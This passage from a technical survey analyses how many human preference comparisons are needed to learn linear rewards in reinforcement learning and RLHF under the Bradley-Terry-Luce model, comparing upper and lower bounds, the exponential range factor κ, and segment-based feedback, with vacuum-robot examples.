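The vacuum robot's owner picks the worse of two runs about once in 22,000 comparisons when their returns differ by 10, and about once in 60,000 when they differ by 11. The learner can distinguish these two cases only by how often she picks the worse run, and even when the difference is 10, there is a 96% chance that she never does so in a thousand comparisons.

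With real people, the loss of information is probably greater because some upsets are slips. Suppose the owner answers at random one time in ten, as Christiano and colleagues assumed. At a difference of 10, slips outnumber the informative upsets by about a thousand to one, and each answer carries roughly 1/1,300 as much information as the BTL model implies.

If all returns lie between 0 and G, no two differ by more than G, and

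κ = 2 + exp(G) + exp(−G).

Zhan and colleagues define κ in the same way, with r_max in place of G, but their printed formula has 2r_max in the exponents where the definition gives r_max. Later in the paper, they use the order exp(r_max), which matches the definition. For G = 5, the correct value of κ is 150, and the printed formula gives 22,028.

The range G can grow with the length of the task. If each of H steps can give a reward of up to 1, then G = H and κ is about exp(H). For H = 20, κ is 485 million. The comparison bound of REGIME contains κ², which is about 2 × 10¹⁷, and even the √κ in the regret bound of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues is 22,000. If the whole reward comes at the end and never exceeds 1, κ stays at 5.1 for every H.

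Dividing all returns by 20 would not help, because the scale of the returns represents how reliably the judge chooses. If all returns lie between 0 and 1, the judge prefers the worst possible run to the best one at least 27% of the time. Few people would make that mistake so often when comparing a robot that has cleaned every room with one that has cleaned none.

These bounds might still be too pessimistic, since their proofs treat every comparison as though it were as uninformative as the worst one.

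### A lower bound for labelled segments

For a related kind of feedback, the exponential factor is real. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, study a judge who does not compare anything. She watches an episode of H steps in m segments of equal length and approves or disapproves of each, with

P(approval) = σ(total reward of the segment).

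The reward of each step is linear in d known features and lies between −r_max and r_max, so r_max here bounds a single step. The learner knows the transition probabilities. Their algorithm explores with randomly drawn weights, much as Wu and Sun's does. After K episodes, its regret is at most of order

exp(H r_max / 2m) · d √(Km),

multiplied by logarithms and by further factors that are polynomial in d, H and r_max. Liu and colleagues also prove that, for r_max ≥ 1/2 and K large enough, every algorithm has regret of at least a constant times the displayed expression on some problem. Better algorithms could remove the polynomial factors, but they cannot remove the exponential.

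The hard problem works as follows.

1. An action is a list of d − 1 plus or minus signs, and there is a hidden list of the same length. Each step earns r_max, minus 2Δ for every sign that differs from the hidden list. The next state is random whatever the agent does, so an action affects only its own reward.
2. The number Δ is so small that wrong signs cost at most 1/2 over a whole segment. Every segment therefore has a total of at least H r_max/m − 1/2, where σ is nearly flat. Let s be the slope at that point, which is of order exp(−H r_max/m).
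3. Flipping one hidden sign changes a segment's total by at most 2ΔH/m. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two possible distributions of a label is then at most ½ · s · (2ΔH/m)². Over all Km labels, this adds up to at most 2Km · s · (ΔH/m)².
4. Setting Δ = m/(8H√(Km · s)) makes that sum 1/32, which is too little to determine the sign reliably. The agent therefore gets a constant fraction of the d − 1 signs wrong over the KH steps. The regret is of order dKHΔ, or d√(Km/s) up to a constant, and substituting for s gives the exponential factor.

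The proof requires K ≥ (d − 1)²/(4ms). With H = 20, r_max = 1, d = 2 and one label per episode, the bound applies only after about 74 million episodes.

The exponential factor comes from the large reward that all actions share. Suppose the robot cleans the whole flat every evening, which is worth 10 with one brush and 9.5 with the other. The owner approves of 99.995% of the runs with the better brush and 99.993% of the runs with the other. The difference between the two rates reaches two standard errors only after about 550,000 labels for each brush.

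### Do comparisons have the same problem?

If the owner compares the two brushes directly, the shared reward cancels. The returns differ by 0.5, so she prefers the better brush 62% of the time, and about 60 comparisons are enough to detect that preference at two standard errors.

The same cancellation happens in the hard problem of Liu and colleagues. With one segment per episode, the returns of any two trajectories differ by at most 1/2. The slope of σ is at least 0.235 in that range, so every comparison is almost as informative as it can be. This problem therefore does not give an exponential lower bound for preferences, though this is an inference from the construction, since their theorem concerns labels.

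The theorem does apply to some comparisons. A BTL judge prefers τ to a fixed trajectory with return 0 with probability σ(r(τ)), which is also the probability of approval. A learner that always compares against such a trajectory therefore faces the same hard problem, however it chooses the other one.

When transitions are random, two runs can differ widely by chance. How much harder this makes learning depends on whether the randomness merely adds to the return or is part of what the learner has to evaluate.

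In the first case, suppose guests leave the flat in a random condition that adds an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 20 to the return, whatever the robot does. The features record the condition. Most pairs of runs now have very different returns, but in about one pair in ten the added amounts are within 1 of each other. The average slope over all pairs is 0.047 instead of 0.25, so learning about the brushes takes roughly five times as many comparisons. The number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the range of the added amount, not exponentially.

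The second case is much worse. Suppose staying on the ground floor has return 10. If the robot goes upstairs, it falls half the time, for a return of 0. Otherwise it earns a fixed return that is either 19 or 21, and the learner knows everything except which. Going upstairs has value 9.5 if the return is 19 and 10.5 if it is 21, so the best policy depends on the answer.

The most informative comparison is between a successful trip upstairs and a run on the ground floor. Their returns differ by either 9 or 11, so the owner picks the ground floor either once in 8,100 comparisons or once in 60,000. Telling these rates apart with 95% confidence takes about 50,000 comparisons. If the ground floor were worth 20 and a successful trip 39 or 41, it would take about 1.1 billion. Choosing different pairs cannot help, because there are only three possible runs and their returns are all far apart.

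This example has linear rewards, with one feature for each outcome. It shows that with random transitions, any algorithm can need a number of comparisons of complete trajectories that grows exponentially with the range of returns. This too is an inference from the BTL model, not one of the published theorems discussed here. Because the example has only three trajectories, it doesn't show how the exponential factor combines with d and H, which a general result would have to establish.

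This difficulty does not arise in a deterministic environment, because no policy is a gamble between outcomes with very different returns. The learner only has to find the best trajectory and does not need to measure how much better it is than a bad one.

### Showing shorter segments

One remedy is to have each comparison cover less of a trajectory. The table gives the factors in Liu and colleagues' lower bound for H = 20 and r_max = 1.

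| Segments per episode | Largest reward of a segment | exp(H r_max / 2m) | Same, times √m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 22,026 | 22,026 |
| 2 | 10 | 148 | 210 |
| 4 | 5 | 12 | 24 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.7 | 8.6 |
| 20 | 1 | 1.6 | 7.4 |

Cutting the episode in half removes 99% of the regret bound, while going from 10 segments to 20 hardly changes it. The factor √m grows because every label brings its own noise, however short the segment. (If the judge gave a noisy total for each segment instead of approving or disapproving, the number of segments would barely matter.)

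When the learner doesn't know the transition probabilities, Liu and colleagues' upper bound keeps the same exponential factor and gains terms that are polynomial in d, H and r_max. If the learner can also choose where to cut the trajectory after seeing it, their bound grows with the sum of 1/σ′(ℓ r_max) over the segment lengths ℓ. For 20 steps, this sum is 44,000 with a cut in the middle and 3.3 million with a cut after step 15. Equal segments give the smallest sum, and choosing the cuts according to the features changes the bound only by logarithmic factors.

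The same arithmetic applies to comparisons of clips. If each step earns between 0 and 1, the returns of two clips, each two steps long, differ by at most 2, so κ falls from 485 million to 9.5.

But shorter clips require the judge to answer more often and to ignore where each clip leads, which Knox and colleagues' experiments suggest people do not do. Shorter clips also don't help if a single step can gain or lose a lot of reward, as when the robot falls down the stairs.

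### Comparing single actions

Zhan and colleagues make use of the judge's foresight instead of assuming it away. In their variant REGIME-action, she sees one state and two actions, and compares the actions by their optimal advantages. As before, the advantage A\*(s, a) is 0 for the best action and negative for any other, by the amount of return that the action gives up. She prefers a₁ to a₀ with probability

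σ(A\*(s, a₁) − A\*(s, a₀)).

Let B_adv be the largest absolute value of any advantage. Two advantages in the same state differ by at most B_adv, so the exponential factor becomes κ_adv = 2 + exp(B_adv) + exp(−B_adv).

B_adv measures how much return the agent loses from one mistake if it acts perfectly afterwards, so it is never larger than the range of returns and can be far smaller. Suppose the robot can earn up to 1 at each of 20 steps, and a wrong turn wastes at most two steps. Then B_adv is 2 and κ_adv is 9.5. If the robot can fall down the stairs at the first step and lose everything, B_adv is 20 and the method gives no improvement.

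The algorithm handles each step h separately.

1. Find the pair of policies whose actions at step h differ most in directions that the chosen pairs have not yet covered. The difference is an average over the states that the first policy reaches.
2. Run the first policy up to step h, and draw one action from each policy in the state it reaches.
3. Repeat this N times, have the judge compare the two actions each time, and fit the advantages by maximum likelihood.
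4. In every state, take the action with the highest estimated advantage.

The learner does no planning at the end, since the advantages already take the future into account. For known transitions, Zhan and colleagues prove that the final policy is ε-optimal if N is at least of order

λ κ_adv² B² R² H² d² / ε², with λ ≥ 4R²,

where R and B bound the lengths of the feature and weight vectors. The judge answers N questions for each step, so the total is HN.

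This also solves the problem with the stairs. The owner now compares going upstairs with staying down, which differ in value by only 0.5, instead of comparing a lucky run with an ordinary one. But to answer correctly, she has to know how likely the robot is to fall and how well it could do afterwards, which may be as hard as solving the task herself.

REGIME-action also requires the advantages to be linear in known features, which linear rewards do not guarantee. In a linear MDP, the best return after each action is linear in the features. The advantage is this return minus a term that depends only on the state, and the term cancels when the judge compares two actions in the same state. In other environments, the assumption must be justified separately.

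### Choosing a better opponent

A learner can also keep the judge's usual task and choose pairs whose outcome is uncertain. With linear rewards, it can learn about large differences from small ones. Suppose a clean room adds 1 to the return, and the owner compares runs that differ only in the number of clean rooms. After 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of the estimated weight of a clean room is 0.07 if the runs differ by one room, 0.05 for two, 0.08 for five and 0.47 for ten. Pairs whose returns differ by about 2.4 are the most informative, and the better run wins 92% of those comparisons. REGIME looks for large feature differences before it has any answers from the judge, so in a large flat it would often choose pairs with an obvious winner.

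Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, turn this idea into an algorithm for language models. R_max is the range of rewards, called G above, and RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model writes a response to a prompt, and the judge compares it with another response to the same prompt. Large ranges are common in this setting, for example when a question has only one correct answer. Xie and colleagues had conjectured in 2024 that exponential dependence on the range might be unavoidable.

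Earlier methods often drew the second response from the original model. Once the model being trained is clearly better, comparing it with the original has the same weakness as comparing against the fixed trajectory in Wang and colleagues' interface. The new algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore replaces the comparison model in stages.

1. Start with the original model as the opponent.
2. For T rounds, compare a response from the current model with one from the opponent. After each answer, refit the model with the DPO likelihood plus a bonus for models that would beat the opponent more often.
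3. Make the result the new opponent, and repeat for about G stages.

Suppose the opponent's responses have reward 0 and the best response has reward 10. The best response wins 99.995% of the time. A response that wins 5 percentage points less often has a reward of about 2.9, and it becomes the next opponent. If the learner estimates win rates to within 5 percentage points at every stage, the following opponents have rewards of about 5.9, 8.5 and 9.7. If it kept the first opponent throughout, it would have to distinguish a win rate of 99.988% for a response with reward 9 from 99.995% for one with reward 10.

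The proof rests on an inequality. Let y\* be the best response, y the model's response and y′ the opponent's. If y is better than y′ by at most 1, then

r(y\*) − r(y) ≤ 20G · [P(y\* beats y′) − P(y beats y′)].

When the opponent is good, a small shortfall in win rate therefore means a small shortfall in reward, with no exponential factor. The inequality holds because y wins at most 73% of the time. Either y\* wins much more often than y, which makes the bracket at least 1/20, or all three rewards are close enough together that σ is steep.

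If there are N candidate rewards, the algorithm finds an ε-optimal policy from about

d G⁷ log N / ε²

comparisons. A seventh power is still large. Ignoring constants, G⁷ is smaller than exp(G) only when G exceeds about 21, although it beats the κ² of some earlier bounds from about 7 onwards.

Chen and colleagues also assume that the preference probabilities are linear in d known features of the pair, whereas a linear reward makes them σ of a linear function. An extension replaces d with a version of the eluder dimension. For linear rewards, the usual bounds on such dimensions contain the ratio of σ's steepest slope to its flattest, which is κ/4. The theorem therefore does not by itself remove κ for linear rewards.

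In the experiments, a reward model judged the comparisons, and the learner was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. After three iterations, SE-POPO won 73.3% of comparisons on held-out prompts, against 73.0% for XPO, the method of Xie and colleagues, and 72.4% for DPO. These small gains are weak evidence for the theory, because the implementation dropped part of the bonus and updated the opponent at every iteration. A separate, more relevant test compared a fixed opponent with an updated one. When the opponent remained the original model, the distribution of rewards hardly moved between the second and third iterations, but it kept improving when the opponent was up to date. The win rates against the original model differed little, as expected where σ is flat.

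### Limiting the damage to the early rounds

For linear rewards, *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* gives a more direct result. In a contextual dueling bandit, the learner sees a situation, such as a prompt, and picks two options for the judge to compare. There are no transitions. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) bounds the regret after T rounds, with honest answers and κ converted, by order

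d B^{1.5} √T + d²B²(κ² + Bκ).

The term that grows with T no longer contains κ. As the learner improves, both options it picks are close to the best one, so their returns are close to each other and the slope is near 0.25. The analysis uses the slope at the actual pair instead of the smallest slope anywhere, so the exponential factor affects only the early rounds, which contribute a fixed term. With d = 10, B = 5 and κ = 150, this fixed term is about 58 million, and the growing term overtakes it only after about 270 billion rounds.

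Two papers from September 2026 extend this local analysis to rewards that need not be linear. *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (2026) aims to remove the exponential factor from the leading term of the regret by bounding the errors in the reward gaps of the two options the learner plays. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) introduces a version of the eluder dimension that accounts for the local slope, and concludes that preferences are statistically as efficient as direct observations of the reward.

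All of these results require a judge who follows the BTL model and can still tell good options apart when they are nearly equal. They also concern options that the learner can choose directly. For trajectories, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues note that measuring errors with the actual slopes removes √κ from the error bound on the weights, but that √κ then returns in the regret bound.

Random transitions make the extension hard. Near the end of learning, a bandit learner compares two options with almost equal returns. A reinforcement learning agent's policies also become more alike as it learns, but the returns from individual runs may still differ widely. For the robot on the stairs, two runs of the best policy may have returns of 0 and 21.

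## Which lower bounds hold for linear rewards, and which are missing?

An upper bound guarantees that a particular algorithm loses at most a certain amount on every problem in a class. A lower bound guarantees that every algorithm loses at least a certain amount on some problem in the class. If the two agree up to constants and logarithms, no other algorithm can do much better in the worst case. If they disagree, there may be a better algorithm or a harder problem.

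The hard problem in a lower bound may depend on the number of rounds T. The vacuum robot loses 0.2 whenever it goes to the hall instead of trying for the living room. Any sensible learner eventually detects a difference this large, and from then on its regret hardly grows. This is compatible with a lower bound of order √T, because the bound uses a problem with smaller differences when T is larger. These differences are small enough that T answers barely reveal them, but the losses still add up to about √T.

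### A judge who cannot reveal the signs

Suppose every option is a list x of d numbers between −1 and 1, and θ = Δγ, where γ is a hidden list of d entries, each 1 or −1, and Δ is a small positive number. An option has return Δ⟨γ, x⟩, so the best option is γ itself, with return dΔ. In each of T rounds, the learner picks two options and a BTL judge compares them. There are no states or transitions.

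1. Flipping one hidden sign changes each option's return by at most 2Δ, so it changes the return difference by at most 4Δ.
2. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two possible distributions of one answer is at most half the largest slope of σ times the squared change. That is ½ · ¼ · (4Δ)² = 2Δ².
3. Over T rounds, the divergences add up to at most 2TΔ², even if the learner chooses its options in light of earlier answers. Setting Δ = 1/(8√T) makes this 1/32.
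4. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, flipping the sign then changes the probability of any event by at most √(1/64) = 1/8. The learner therefore behaves almost the same way whichever sign is true.
5. If it behaved exactly the same way, its losses from that coordinate under the two signs would average Δ per round. The allowance of 1/8 lowers this average to no less than 7Δ/8.
6. Adding up d coordinates and T rounds gives an average regret of at least (7/8) · dTΔ = (7/64) · d√T over all lists of signs. At least one list must have a regret this large.

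For d = 10 and a million rounds, Δ is 1/8,000. A learner that guesses at random loses 1,250 in total, and every algorithm loses at least 1,094 on some list of signs.

The bound does not contain κ. Return differences in this problem are at most d/(4√T), so the slope of σ is close to its maximum of 1/4. Every answer is therefore nearly as informative as possible, but learning is slow because all the options have nearly equal returns.

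Showing the judge more options at once would not help if she only names the winner. Li, Zhao and Gu (2024), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits*, cite a lower bound of order d√T for a judge who picks one of q options with probability proportional to the exponential of its return. The bound does not depend on q because, when one sign flips in the sign problem, the divergence of an answer is at most ½ · (2Δ)² times the variance of the winner's value in that coordinate. That value lies between −1 and 1, so its variance is at most 1 and the divergence is again at most 2Δ², a limit that two options with opposite values already reach.

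A judge who compares every pair among n trajectories supplies more information. For this kind of feedback, *Human-in-the-loop* proves an upper bound in which the part of the regret due to unknown preferences shrinks by a factor of √n for the same number of trajectories. The judge has to give n(n − 1)/2 answers per round.

### Lower bounds for dueling bandits

The sign problem is a dueling bandit, since the learner chooses its options directly. *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models* (Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier, 2022) proves a lower bound of order d√T for features in [−1, 1]^d, even under a more lenient measure called weak regret. Weak regret counts only the better of the learner's two options in each round, so it is zero for a learner that always includes the best option. This leniency helps little in the sign problem. If a learner facing a hundred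 unknown signs tries a random guess and its exact opposite, the better of the two has only about 54 signs right on average.

For features of length at most 1, Bengs and colleagues state the smaller lower bound √(dT). The average regret can still reach d√T in long runs, as rescaling the sign problem shows. Dividing its features by √d and multiplying its weights by √d leaves every return unchanged. The features then have length at most 1, and so do the weights once T exceeds d²/64.

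The bound changes if the learner has only a few options in each round. For A options, *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2020) proves a lower bound of order √(dT) when T is at least d². The proof relates T comparisons to 2T rounds of an ordinary linear bandit, in which the learner picks one option and sees a noisy score. This kind of reduction suits the BTL model well because the judge's answer can be computed from two noisy scores. As Bengs and colleagues point out, a BTL judge behaves as if she added independent Gumbel noise to each return and picked the larger result.

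Li and colleagues list algorithms with regret of order √(dT log A), within a factor of √(log A) of the lower bound. The best option in the sign problem can be any of 2^d sign vectors. With A = 2^d, √(dT log A) becomes about d√T, so the bounds for few and for many options are consistent.

Li and colleagues' own algorithm attains regret of d√T up to logarithmic factors, also with infinitely many options. In each round, it draws two weight vectors independently and plays the best option under each. Because ordinary posterior sampling is suboptimal in the worst case for linear bandits, the algorithm gives extra probability to weight vectors under which the best available option would have beaten the past opponents by a wide margin. Its regret bound suggests that random draws alone do not force the additional factor of √d in the bound of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, who also draw weights at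 random.

The dependence on d and T is therefore settled for linear dueling bandits. The range of returns matters less here than in reinforcement learning, because the leading term of the regret bound for dueling bandits with adversarial feedback does not depend on κ.

### Adding unknown transitions

A reinforcement learning agent may have to learn the transitions as well as the reward. *Human-in-the-loop* gives a lower bound for both tasks together. Its transitions follow a linear mixture model with d_P unknown weights, and the probability that the judge prefers τ1 to τ0 is linear in d_T known features of the pair. Every algorithm has regret of at least order

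d_P√T + d_T√T

on some problem of this kind.

The proof starts from a different type of feedback, in which each episode ends with a label of 1 or 0, such as success or failure. We can use an algorithm that learns from preferences to learn from these labels as follows.

1. Ask the algorithm for two policies and run each of them once.
2. If the two labels differ, tell the algorithm that the judge preferred the run labelled 1. If they agree, flip a fair coin to decide the winner.
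3. Repeat with the algorithm's next two policies.

If the runs have success probabilities g(τ1) and g(τ0), the simulated judge prefers τ1 with probability ½(1 + g(τ1) − g(τ0)). For success rates of 80% and 50%, this is 65%. This probability is linear in the features whenever g is, so the algorithm's guarantee applies. An algorithm that learned quickly from preferences would therefore also learn quickly from labels, so any lower bound for learning from labels also limits learning from preferences.

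The proof for labels combines two older results. One treats the task as ordinary reinforcement learning, where unknown transitions alone cause regret of order d_P√T. The other treats each trajectory as an option in a linear bandit, which gives regret of order d_T√T. An algorithm's regret is at least the larger of these two bounds, which is at least half their sum.

The paper's upper bound for the same setting is d_P√(HT) + d_T√T, up to logarithmic factors. Its transition term is larger than the lower bound's by a factor of √H, which the paper conjectures a more careful analysis of the algorithm would remove.

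The lower bound has no H because all scores are probabilities between 0 and 1, however long the episode is, and the transition model is the same at every step. The paper notes that the older result on transitions gives d_P√(H³T) if returns can reach H and the transitions may differ between steps. This stronger bound also holds for a BTL judge. The hard problem behind it has exact rewards, so a learner who sees them can simulate the judge by calculating both returns and flipping a coin weighted by σ of their difference. An algorithm that beat the bound using the judge's answers could therefore also beat it using the rewards, which the older result rules out.

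The factor κ, by contrast, is absent because the simulated judge's preference probability changes at the same rate everywhere, so there is no flat region where her answers become uninformative. *Human-in-the-loop*'s claim that its algorithm is near-optimal in the linear setting applies to such judges. For a BTL judge, the paper's bound on the eluder dimension contains the square of the ratio of σ's steepest slope to its flattest. That ratio is κ/4, so the preference term in the upper bound becomes about κd√T, while the lower bound remains d√T.

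### Noisy totals

Some judges can give a number. In another setting of Liu and colleagues, the learner sees the total reward of each of an episode's m equal segments, plus noise. Every step contributes its own independent noise, with a standard deviation of about 1. For known transitions, they prove upper and lower bounds that both have order

d√(HT)

after T episodes, apart from logarithms. The lower bound requires T to be at least (d − 1)²/(H r_max²), where r_max bounds the reward of a single step. The number of segments appears only inside a logarithm of the upper bound. For approval labels, by contrast, shorter segments remove an exponential factor.

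The sign problem shows why shorter segments don't help. An action is a list of d − 1 signs. Each sign that matches the corresponding hidden sign adds Δ to the step's reward, and each wrong sign subtracts Δ. Flipping one hidden sign changes a segment's total by at most 2ΔH/m, and the noise in that total has variance H/m. For normally distributed noise, the divergence is the squared change divided by twice the variance, so it is at most 2Δ²H/m. An agent sees mT totals in T episodes, so the divergences add up to at most 2Δ²HT, which doesn't depend on m. With Δ = 1/(8√(HT)), this bound is again 1/32, and the regret over HT steps is of order d√(HT).

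Cutting every segment in half doubles the number of totals. It also halves the effect of a sign on each total but reduces the noise only by a factor of √2, so the learner gains nothing. This result depends on how the noise grows with segment length.

| Standard deviation of the noise in a segment of ℓ steps | Information per episode about a difference in step reward | Best number of segments |
|---|---|---|
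| Proportional to √ℓ | Proportional to H | Makes no difference |
| The same for every length | Proportional to H²/m | One |
| Proportional to ℓ | Proportional to m | As many as possible |

The top row is the setting of Liu and colleagues. The second row includes a judge who can rate a recording of any length to within half a point. Such a judge should watch whole episodes. Approval labels behave the same way when rewards are small, because σ then has about the same slope for every segment. The bottom row is close to Ren and Xie's lower bound for offline learning, where label noise can be as large as H/2.

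The algorithm behind the upper bound starts with an exploration phase, in which it plays a mixture of policies chosen to maximize the smallest eigenvalue of the data matrix (an E-optimal design). It then always picks the policy with the highest plausible value. A standard linear bandit algorithm would skip the exploration phase and could end up with overly wide confidence intervals. Exploration adds a fixed term to the regret with a factor of H⁵, or 3.2 million for H = 20, so d√(HT) describes the regret only in very long runs.

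For unknown transitions, the upper bound of Liu and colleagues grows to about d^{5/2}H²√T when r_max is 1. The lower bound of d√(HT) still applies, because not knowing the transitions cannot make the problem easier. The two bounds differ by a factor of d^{3/2}H^{3/2}, part of which probably reflects the inherent difficulty of learning the transitions.

The same calculation works for BTL comparisons of whole trajectories. If the weights are the same at every step, a small reward difference per step adds up over H steps, while the judge's noise does not grow with H. The lower bound is then of order d√T, a factor of √H smaller than for noisy totals. If every step has its own weights, there are Hd unknown signs instead of d, and the bound becomes Hd√T.

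### How many answers are necessary

The sign problem also gives a lower bound on the number of answers the learner needs. Suppose it asks N questions and then has to commit to one option. By the same steps, with N in place of T, its expected shortfall is at least 7d/(64√N) for some list of signs. An expected shortfall of at most ε therefore requires

N ≥ 0.012 · d²/ε².

With separate weights at each step, d becomes Hd and the bound becomes 0.012 · H²d²/ε².

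With B = R = 1, Zhan and colleagues' guarantee for REGIME uses on the order of κ²d²H⁵/ε² comparisons. The powers of d and ε match the lower bound and are therefore correct, so only the factors κ² and H³ remain unexplained. For H = 1, d = 10, ε = 0.1 and κ = 5.1, the lower bound is 120 answers and the formula κ²d²/ε² gives 260,000. Of this roughly 2,200-fold difference, κ² contributes a factor of 26, and the small constant in the lower bound accounts for the rest.

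*Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (2023) studies a simpler problem with A unrelated options, where the best option beats every other by the same margin Δ. A learner with a good enough regret guarantee must make at least on the order of A/Δ² queries. With one-hot features, A equals the number of features d, so this bound grows like d instead of d².

None of these bounds contains κ. The example of the robot on the stairs showed that κ can matter when a policy's return depends on chance, and it can matter much more if we change the odds. Suppose cleaning the hall always has return 1, while going upstairs succeeds one time in 20 and otherwise has return 0. The return on success is either 19 or 21, but we don't know which. Going upstairs then has value 0.95 or 1.05, so the best policy depends on which return is correct.

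The most informative comparison is between a successful trip upstairs and a hall run. The owner picks the hall once in 66 million comparisons if the trip has return 19, and once in 485 million if it has return 21. Telling these rates apart with 95% confidence takes about 400 million answers. The earlier example had the same largest return, 21, and needed about 50,000 answers, although a wrong decision there lost 0.5 instead of 0.05.

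For a general range of returns G, let a successful trip have a return near G and a probability of 1/G. An error of ε in the value of the policy then corresponds to an error of Gε in the return of a successful trip, and a comparison with the hall has a slope of about exp(1 − G). The number of answers is therefore at least of order

κ / (G²ε²)

for small ε. This calculation follows from the BTL model and is not one of the published theorems discussed here. It suggests that one power of κ is unavoidable, apart from the factor G², which is only about (log κ)². REGIME has two powers, while the bound of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, κd³/ε², has one. In terms of regret, the same example gives at least order √(κT)/G for large T. A learner that compares trajectories with random outcomes therefore cannot, in general, remove κ from the leading term, as bandit algorithms can.

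### How the bounds compare

The table leaves out constants, logarithms and norm bounds. A dagger marks lower bounds that come from the calculations above rather than from a published theorem. C stands for state-action coverage, and Λ for the uncertainty of the best policy in feature space.

| Setting | Feedback | Upper bound | Lower bound | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, many options | BTL comparisons | d√T | d√T | Range of returns |
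| Bandit, A options per round | BTL comparisons | √(dT log A) | √(dT) | √(log A) |
| Online, known transitions | Noisy totals | d√(HT) | d√(HT) | None |
| Online, known transitions | Approval of m segments | exp(H r_max/2m) · d√(mT), times polynomial factors | exp(H r_max/2m) · d√(mT) | Polynomial factors |
| Online, known transitions, same weights at every step | BTL comparisons | κd√T | d√T, and √(κT)/G † | How d and κ combine |
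| Online, unknown transitions | Noisy totals | d^{5/2}H²√T | d√(HT) | d^{3/2}H^{3/2} |
| Online, unknown linear mixture | Comparisons with linear probabilities | d_P√(HT) + d_T√T | d_P√T + d_T√T | √H in the first term |
| Online, unknown linear MDP | BTL comparisons | dH√T · max(H^{3/2}, κ) | dH√T † | max(H^{3/2}, κ) |
| Answers for an ε-optimal policy, separate weights at each step | BTL comparisons | κ²d²H⁵/ε² | H²d²/ε² †, and κ/(G²ε²) † | H³, and how d and κ combine |
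| Offline, single decision | BTL comparisons | κΛ√(d/n) | Λ√(d/n) | κ |
| Offline, several steps | Scalar trajectory feedback | H⁴C/ε² | H⁴/ε² | Dependence on C |
| Offline, several steps | BTL comparisons | H⁴C/ε², times constants of the preference model | H²/ε² † | H², C and those constants |

For linear MDPs, Mao and colleagues exclude large factors when they call their bound near-optimal. The gap in the table is a factor of at least 89 for H = 20, and it grows exponentially with the range of returns once κ exceeds H^{3/2}.

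### What the lower bounds leave open

None of the theorems above shows how d, H and κ combine when the learner compares trajectories, and joining the two hard examples does not settle it. Suppose a successful trip upstairs has a return near 20 that also depends on d hidden signs. The learner can compare two successful trips, so the 20 cancels and learning the signs takes only about d²/ε² answers. Only the overall level of the return requires lopsided comparisons. The total number of answers is therefore something like d²/ε² + κ/(G²ε²), whereas the known upper bounds multiply κ by a power of d.

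A learner would face more lopsided comparisons if the judge only compared runs with the same starting state, such as two responses to one prompt. With d starting states, each with its own separate gamble, the learner could not have successful runs from different states compared, and it would need d times κ/(G²ε²) comparisons. This is still smaller than κd³/ε² by a factor of about d²G². A lower bound that matches the upper bounds would require a problem with many more directions that only lopsided comparisons can reveal.

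The same uncertainty applies to the number of human answers REGIME uses. None of the results above shows whether one algorithm could achieve κd²/ε², which would combine REGIME's d² with the linear dependence on κ in Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' bound.

For offline preferences, the correct power of H in the loss is still unknown. The sign problem with one unknown sign per step gives a loss of at least order H/√n after n comparisons, while Ren and Xie's upper bound corresponds to H²/√n. The lower bound holds for every dataset, however well it covers the best policy, because the proof applies even to a learner that can choose any pairs to compare.

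All these lower bounds count samples and allow the learner unlimited computation. If the score may depend on arbitrary features of the whole trajectory, computation can be the only difficulty. Suppose a robot makes H yes-or-no choices, and the only feature is 1 if those choices satisfy a given logical formula and 0 otherwise. The learner knows that the weight is 1, so it needs no feedback from the judge. Finding the best trajectory still means solving the satisfiability problem, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm.

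That obstacle does not arise for linear MDPs, where Wu and Sun's algorithm runs in polynomial time and has regret of order √T. Its regret bound grows like d³, while the bound of Mao and colleagues grows like d. A computational lower bound would have to show that no polynomial-time algorithm can close this gap. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues reduce the dependence to d^{3/2} by assuming that a reinforcement learning algorithm can already find a nearly optimal policy for any given reward weights. This suggests that much of the d³ comes from planning and learning the transitions, and less from the comparisons.

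## What happens when the reward is not linear in the known features?

The error bounds for linear rewards hold only if some weight vector reproduces every return exactly. This condition can fail because the features leave out something the judge cares about, because a neural network changes the features during training, or because no single reward explains the judge's answers.

### A missing interaction

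Suppose the vacuum robot can also mop. Let v be 1 if it vacuums during a run and 0 otherwise, and let m do the same for mopping. Either task alone has return 1, but doing both on the same evening turns the dust into mud and has return −1. The true return is therefore

r = v + m − 3vm.

A learner whose only features are v and m has no weight for the product vm. The table shows what it learns from unlimited BTL comparisons of different kinds. The best possible return is 1.

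| What the owner compares | Fitted weights | Predicted return for both tasks | Robot's choice | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tasks with parking | (1, 1) | 2 | Both tasks | −1 |
| The same, but 2% of comparisons are of both tasks with parking | (0.88, 0.88) | 1.76 | Both tasks | −1 |
| All six pairs of runs, equally often | (−0.39, −0.39) | −0.79 | Parking | 0 |

In the top row, the model predicts the owner's answers perfectly, yet the robot picks the worst of its four options. Pessimism doesn't help, because the feature vector (1, 1) is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the learner treats it as well covered by the data. More comparisons of the same kind only make the learner more confident in the wrong choice.

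More varied comparisons do not solve the problem either. If the owner compares runs only with parking, the robot keeps making mud until a third of the comparisons include a run with both tasks. Above that share, both weights become negative and the robot parks. It never chooses a single task, because two equal weights cannot rank doing one task above both parking and doing both tasks. Adding the product vm as a third feature would let the learner find the correct weights (1, 1, −3).

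The middle row shows that a good fit is compatible with a large loss. On 98% of the comparisons, the predicted preference probability is off by only 2.4 percentage points, but the robot loses 2 every evening. If runs with both tasks were even rarer in the data, the average error would move towards zero, but this loss would not shrink.

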